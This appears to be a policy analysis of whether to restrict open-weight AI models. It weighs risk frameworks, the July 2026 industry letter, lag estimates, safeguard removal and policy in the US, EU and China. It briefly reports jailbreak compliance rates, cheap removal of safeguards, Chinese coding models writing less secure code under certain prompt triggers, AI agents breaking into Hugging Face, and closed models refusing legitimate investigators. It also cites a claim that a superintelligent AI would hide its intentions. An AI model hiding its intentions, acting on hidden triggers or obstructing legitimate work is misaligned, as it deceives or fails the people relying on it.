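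Tse and colleagues go further in the framework they published in November 2026, which sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even after someone removed the safeguards or retrained the model for harm.
- **Yellow:** the developer should release the model in stages, restrict it to approved users or offer it through an API while considering whether to publish the weights.
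- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release because the model has crossed a "red line" for a danger such as biological or cyber attacks.

The red lines come from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That framework relied partly on identity checks, filters and monitoring to manage models in the yellow zone, but a developer loses all three when it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. Because of the uncertainty about tamper-resistant safeguards, they also want assessors to judge a model by the worst that a well-funded attacker could make it do.

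A developer places a model in a zone by considering the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues prefer an overall judgement to a separate test for each factor. An overall judgement is flexible, but two developers could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework.

They recommend the most intensive testing for models that exceed the best closed ones, and only light measures for models well below them. As closed models improve, a model with a fixed level of dangerous ability would gradually qualify for less scrutiny. Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack even though it was significantly below the best closed models in cybersecurity. A developer could avoid this problem by giving the red lines priority over the comparison with closed models.

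Tse and colleagues present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Z.ai helped write the framework, so this isn't an independent endorsement. It does show that a leading Chinese developer publicly accepts that some models need a delay.

### Common methods, separate decisions

Developers have begun to agree on how to assess an open-weight release. OpenAI, Concordia AI and Z.ai all favour testing what attackers could do with altered weights, comparing the model with existing ones and considering the total effect of successive releases. Outsiders can also point to OpenAI's tests and Z.ai's delay when they ask other companies to do the same.

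Developers are still far from a shared norm for deciding which models to publish. With such a norm, they would expect each other to follow it, but the delay to GLM-5.3 in August 2026 surprised people who follow Chinese AI closely. eWeek reported that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. Three months later, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Each company still chooses its own tests and limits, and can change them.

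A developer would give clearer evidence of a norm by keeping a finished model private because it had crossed a limit that other developers also accepted, even though a competitor was about to publish a similar model. The developers of gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all released the weights, so these cases don't provide that evidence.

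## Arguments for and against restricting open-weight models

Developers set their own limits on what they release, so a government that thinks a model is too dangerous to publish must either restrict it by law or accept the release. This choice became urgent in the United States in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best US models at a fraction of their price. Some officials considered banning Chinese open-weight models, and much of the technology industry objected.

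"Restriction" can mean several policies. A government can ban developers from publishing certain weights, ban its own agencies or companies from using certain models, or require tests and block only the models that fail. Evidence for one policy may be irrelevant to another. For example, if a model writes insecure code, a government has reason to keep it out of its own offices, but not necessarily to stop other people from downloading it.

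The case for blocking publication needs five premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Some coming open-weight models will give serious help with cyber or biological attacks.
2. After release, neither safeguards nor recall can prevent this.
3. Attackers gain more from such models than defenders do.
4. A restriction would work even though the leading open-weight models are Chinese and copies persist.
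5. The gain in safety outweighs the loss to competition, research and national independence.

### The July 2026 letter and the replies to it

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Huang shared in July and Nvidia published, is dated 24 July. Its 25 original signatories make the economic case for open weights and also address safety. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of what they publish and modified versions are hard to trace. But they think prohibition is the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine, and a country that relies on a few closed systems has a few points where everything can fail at once.

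The signatories ask the government for computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets and tests. They also ask it to avoid "premature restrictions", which allows for restrictions later, but they don't name any model capability that would justify them. They defend distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, and want the law to target only unlawful extraction from closed models.

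Microsoft organised the letter, and 235 companies had signed it by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Most of the large backers had something to gain. Nvidia sells the processors that AI models run on. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services, and that many backers want to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic.

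OpenAI's position is unclear. It signed late, along with Google. But according to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which undercut their prices. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned on 17 August about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art.

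Dario Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger exists whether or not a model's weights are published, since the most dangerous model might be given only to an army. His second fear is misuse in cyber or biological attacks, where he thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones. He argues that banning US businesses from using Chinese models would address neither fear, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

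Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants tighter controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models, and critics including White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledges that a ban on open-weight models would shield US AI companies from competition but denies that this is his aim. Mandatory tests could also limit competition, though less than a ban would. If the tests measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed, an open-weight model may fail while a closed developer could still sell an equally capable model behind a filter.

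Mozilla signed the letter. It argues that an off switch affects only a company's own customers, which mainly challenges premise 4. Krikorian adds that control is shifting from models to the software around them, which determines what an application can access and remember. He finds it telling that the loudest safety warnings came just as cheap models pushed competition into that software, though he attributes this to incentives, not a conspiracy. Mozilla has a commercial interest too. It doesn't sell a leading model, but it funds Mozilla.ai, which builds tools for open models.

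The blogger Scott Alexander expects open release to become unsustainable but opposes fighting for a ban now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that politicians rarely act on a threat until it has caused some damage, and then overreact. He expects AI to make criminals somewhat more effective before it makes them catastrophically effective, so he predicts that a moderate attack will come first and that governments will respond by banning open weights. He would rather safety advocates reserve their political influence for superintelligent AI that might turn against people, because he thinks such a system would hide its intentions until it was too late. Alexander does not sell AI models, but he has a political interest in how the AI safety movement uses its influence.

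He recognises one serious objection himself. Biological attacks are so rare that AI might go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold before anyone tries one. A ban after the first attack would also come too late to stop the release of the model the attackers had used. It could still prevent the release of stronger models, so waiting is reasonable only if the models already in circulation by then can't cause a disaster.

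### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Researchers usually estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one matches on a set of tasks, then counting the months between their releases. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does this for cybersecurity, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) does it for cybersecurity and general ability. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited a longer-term average from the research institute Epoch AI in testimony to Congress.

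| Comparison | Ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models and the best US models, since 2023 | General | 7 months on average | Epoch AI, cited by Mahmood |
| GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | General | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | Cybersecurity | 4 months | UK AISI and CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | Cybersecurity | 5 months | UK AISI |

UK AISI's own tests in 2025 had put open models 6 to 10 months behind in cybersecurity, so they have been catching up on these tasks. Epoch AI's figure compares two countries, so it reflects differences in chips and money as well as the choice to publish weights.

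These figures suggest roughly when an open-weight model may match today's closed ones, but they don't measure the difference in ability. A model five months behind is 10 points worse on a test if closed models gain 2 points a month, and 30 points worse if they gain 6. The length of the lag also doesn't show whether either model is dangerous.

The choice of tasks matters as well. UK AISI based its estimates on narrow exercises rather than whole attacks, and warns that these estimates don't predict whether open models will reproduce the more recent jumps made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, two independent tests of GLM-5.2 support a claim that the model is competitive at assisting security analysts, but not that it equals the Mythos models at developing attacks.

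GLM-5.3, which followed two months later, makes that caution less reassuring. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on finding known flaws in Z.ai's own tests, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and trailed only those two at developing working attacks. According to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a US developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Both results come from interested parties, since Z.ai was promoting its model and US developers compete with Z.ai.

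Experts also disagree about how alarming it is for a model to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April as too dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cyber benchmarks at launch. But OpenAI can monitor and block GPT-5.5 users, so an uneventful launch is weak evidence about what would happen if anyone could run such a model without monitoring.

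Counting the months by which open-weight models trail closed ones also ignores who could use the closed models. Ordinary attackers never had access to Mythos Preview, so an equally capable open-weight model would give them those abilities for the first time, however much later it was released.

There is already some evidence of real-world attacks. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The case is worrying, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed or whether the attacker could have used something else. If the attacker used the model through a paid service, a ban on publishing weights would have made no difference.

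Premise 1 is well supported for cyberattacks but still unproven for biological attacks, where the evidence is much thinner. In 2025, OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss stayed below the company's danger level, and a lag in hacking ability doesn't predict progress in laboratory work.

### Safeguards after release

Few people dispute premise 2 for today's models. The signatories of the July letter accept that developers lose control of published weights, and the House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Filtering the training data is a more lasting protection, but researchers have shown this mainly for biology and in small models, and it is poorly suited to cybersecurity. So the premise could become false for biology but remain true for hacking.

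*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the US think tank Manhattan Institute, cites CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for US models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted attempts to hijack it at least as well as any DeepSeek model. The institute suggests that China's weaker safeguards may be deliberate, but the figures could equally reflect how much each company spent on safety. They do show that an open-weight model can protect ordinary users from tricks and accidents. But they describe the models as released and have little bearing on a determined attacker, who can retrain either model, so they don't settle whether open-weight models should be restricted.

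The letter's signatories are right that closed models can also fail. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models. But a closed developer that discovers misuse can cut off access or correct the model for everyone, and premise 2 depends on this difference between closed and open models.

### Attackers and defenders

The signatories think broad access helps defenders, and they can point to Hugging Face, whose investigators turned to a Chinese open-weight model when closed ones refused to help. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely in general. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. He wants tests to settle such questions.

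The main reason to treat biology and cybersecurity separately is that defenders can respond faster in cybersecurity. A programmer can use the same model an attacker uses to find a flaw, then write a patch and distribute it within days, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast. However, many organisations are slow to install patches, and an attacker can still exploit the flaw in any that haven't done so.

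The balance in cybersecurity also depends on what else defenders can use. A large bank may get vetted access to the strongest closed models, so an open-weight release adds little to its defences and much more to its attackers' abilities. A small hospital, or a bank in a country whose companies can't get that access, may have no comparable model until someone publishes the weights of one. Closed developers could therefore strengthen the case for restricting open weights by giving far more defenders access, and they weaken it whenever their safeguards block legitimate investigators.

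Alexander offers two reasons not to panic. First, closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which gives their owners time to warn others and prepare. Second, bioterrorists have usually been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. But past attackers often failed for lack of expertise, which a strong model might supply, so their record is less reassuring. If premise 1 is true for biology, premise 3 probably is too. In cybersecurity, nobody has shown whether attackers or defenders gain more.

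### Whether a restriction would work

Copies of today's models will persist whatever governments do. This is a good argument against trying to recall those models, but not against restricting the next one, which may be far more capable. A restriction has to reach the next model's developer, which is likely to be Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models, most of which come from China.

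If only the United States banned its developers from publishing powerful weights, attackers would use Chinese models and lose very little, because US open-weight models are mostly behind the Chinese ones already. The ban would therefore hardly delay them. Measured lags are sometimes taken to show a delay of several months, but they compare Chinese open models with US closed ones.

A ban on using Chinese models would be easier to enforce against US companies than against criminals. The government could also order US hosting platforms and cloud companies to drop a dangerous model. This would hinder some attackers, because the largest models need expensive hardware, but people could still download the weights from sites outside the United States.

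Controls on chips and distillation act earlier, before anyone has weights to publish. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only if applied at the right points in the process. Amodei thinks China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without US chips, and that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best US ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. If he is right, better enforcement might keep Chinese models further behind, though his accusations also suggest that companies can get around the present controls.

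The size of the lag doesn't show how much each of these controls contributes to it, or how long a lag would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models months behind, yet commentators keep describing China as about to win. A country that always wants a larger lead will never decide it has enough time to prepare for the next open release.

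Only an agreement that included China could reliably stop publication. Amodei believes limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would also suffer from them. Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3 suggests that Chinese developers might accept some limits on cyber abilities too. But premise 4 is the weakest of the five for any restriction one country could adopt alone.

### What a restriction would cost

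Premise 5 depends heavily on premise 4. Let H be the harm that publishing a model would be expected to add, e the share of that harm a restriction would prevent, and C the value that people would lose. The restriction is worthwhile if

e × H > C

A US-only ban on publishing model weights would prevent very little of the harm from open release, so the benefits lost could outweigh the harm prevented even if the total harm were large. An international agreement limited to a few extremely capable models might be justified, since it would prevent more of the harm and lose only the benefits of releasing those models.

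Restricting open-weight models would substantially reduce competition. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, and the Manhattan Institute argues that this pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The effect on research would depend on which models were restricted. Much of the research that needs complete access uses models such as OLMo and Pythia, so a ban on all open-weight models would end that work. A limit on only the most powerful models would barely affect it, because OLMo and Pythia are far weaker than the models a sensible limit would cover.

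National independence is the most complicated of the three. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for US models. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models processed 1.2% of tokens in late 2024, and by April 2026 Chinese laboratories handled more than 45%, according to the Manhattan Institute. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that US rules penalising open models would cede this market to other countries. In response to the same situation, Hedlin wants the United States to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. For users outside the United States, open weights also protect against US government decisions, such as the order that took Fable 5 offline in June.

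The congressional committees fear dependence on China instead. They compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei. US carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think models will be even harder to replace because companies adapt and rename them. The comparison is a useful warning about hidden suppliers, but it exaggerates China's hold over existing users. A company that has downloaded the weights can keep running them even if the developer stops publishing. It would lose future versions, which could matter a great deal because the field moves so fast.

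There is also evidence that some Chinese models write less secure code in particular circumstances. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. In June the consultancy Booz Allen reported tests in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when the prompt identified the user as a US government employee. The Manhattan Institute, which cites both studies, acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. Uren finds the congressional report "a bit handwavy" on security, because hidden faults are a danger in any AI system. These findings are a reason to keep untested models out of sensitive systems, but they do not support a ban on publishing weights.

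### The US government's uncertain position

President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary programme in which developers submit their most advanced models for government testing before release. Companies may face more pressure than "voluntary" suggests. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the White House asked OpenAI in June to limit its next model to users the government had approved, and calls the reviews "nominally voluntary".

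Journalists have given different accounts of whether the White House's AI testing framework includes open-weight models. Officials described the framework to companies at a private meeting on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it covered only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that officials had defined this threshold so vaguely that companies might interpret it differently. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported that open models were exempt. The Straits Times, in *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, added that the exemption included Chinese models.

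Nine days later, however, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they matched the best closed ones. The administration may have changed its mind. Outsiders couldn't check because, according to CBS News, the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September. Even if the programme does include open models, it is voluntary, so Chinese developers have little reason to take part.

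Officials have also sent mixed signals about promoting open models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in August that open models had a "tremendous role" to play. But the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security, published that month, leaves out open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

The federal testing centre is poorly equipped to run a larger programme. CAISI, which helped to test Kimi K3, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's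 staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others hope that closer ties to the president will bring it more money.

Congress has focused on where Americans use Chinese models. The committees' report of 20 November makes 12 recommendations. They would ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal civilian agencies already have to exclude DeepSeek. The committees also want a national programme to build US open-weight models, with public computing power, shared tests and guaranteed federal customers. The programme would include lawful access to leading US models for training, a form of approved distillation that Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic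 to hate.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, also promotes US models without restricting publication. It would direct the Commerce Department to identify what discourages people from adopting them and to work with their developers. The department would also publish assessments of leading models from "foreign adversaries", covering data security, censorship and help with weapons, among other risks. A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, five days after its introduction, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The full committee still had to consider it.

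### Policy in the EU and China

The EU treats open source mainly as a way to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encourages public bodies to buy European AI, especially open-source products. In January 2026 the Commission began consulting on a wider strategy for open-source technology, which it presented as a matter of sovereignty, security and competitiveness. The AI Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk are already close to a capability-based rule, although the Act uses training compute as a rough proxy for capability.

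China's government promotes open release more actively. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". According to the House Homeland Security Committee, state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help developers keep operating despite heavy losses. The committee also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning users would find it hard to leave. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the state-run Global Times, instead presents China's policy as inclusive and cooperative. It accuses the US Congress of "double standards" for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones.

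China's support for openness may not last. Some recent licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to its most advanced models. If it did so for commercial or military reasons, it would achieve much of what advocates of restriction want and leave companies that had built on Chinese models without a supplier.

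### Tests triggered by capability

Mandatory testing doesn't require assuming in advance that open models are either safe or dangerous. Amodei thinks there is close to a consensus for it, at least for the most capable models, with an exemption for start-ups and academic groups whose models are weaker. The July letter's signatories also say they favour rigorous evaluation, though they don't ask the government to require it.

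The main difficulty is deciding when restrictions should apply. A draft bill from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require companies that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and submit to independent audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The sponsors have since introduced the audit provisions as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A revenue threshold spares small companies from paperwork, but it suits open-weight models poorly because a small company's model is just as dangerous as a large company's once anyone can download it.

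A computation threshold is easier to apply than testing every model, but it can miss efficient models such as DeepSeek R1, which falls well below the EU's threshold. Regulators could use a low computation threshold to decide which models need a quick test, then thoroughly test only those that score well. For open-weight models, the thorough tests should include retraining the model to see how harmful it can be made, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

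The draft bill would give the federal centre $300 million over three years, ten times its present budget. The centre would need that money and the freedom to publish results that embarrass the government or a large company. Testing would also have to cover Chinese developers to make much difference. Until China agrees, the United States could require a test before US platforms host a model, which would slow the spread of a dangerous model but not stop it. Even so, testing is the most promising of the middle proposals, because the results would help settle premises 1 and 3 whether or not governments then restricted anything.

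### Delayed release

Delaying the release of a model's weights lets defenders use the model before attackers can. This makes most sense in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws. The two-week delay Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3 is long enough to warn the maintainers of important software, but not for every hospital or water company to install the fixes. In biology, even a delay of several months would achieve little if the defence is a vaccine that takes years to develop.

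Open models lag behind closed ones, which already creates an unplanned delay. The delay helps defenders only if they can use the closed models in the meantime, so a sensible rule might count the waiting period from the date when defenders received broad access to a comparable model. A developer could then publish promptly if defenders had already had six months to prepare, but would have to wait if its own model was the first to reach that level. Competitors would have to follow the same rule, because otherwise a cautious developer would lose customers to a rival that publishes at once, and attackers would get a similar model anyway.

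### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

US AI companies want to cooperate against security threats and distillation, but competition law makes them wary, so they have asked Congress for a "safe harbor" from liability. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it only to companies that release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because US releases are occasional and unpredictable.

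The proposal would give closed developers a reason to publish models. It would also address dependence on China by offering an alternative instead of banning what people already use. But the institute admits that few models would be suitable, because they must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that rivals can copy the companies' best work.

The measured lags suggest that this range is narrow. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four to six months old, so a US company would have to publish a model at least that recent to compete with it. By autumn 2026, models of that age included some with the hacking abilities that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. A company could try to publish a version with strong general abilities and weak cyber skills, perhaps using removable modules, but researchers have not yet shown that this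 works in a leading model.

Congress would also have to decide what happens when a model fails its evaluation. If the company kept its antitrust protection, it could avoid publishing by submitting models that were bound to fail. If it lost the protection, it would have a strong reason to press the evaluators for a pass. To avoid both problems, Congress could let the company publish an older or weaker model instead, with a minimum standard set by people who have no stake in the result.
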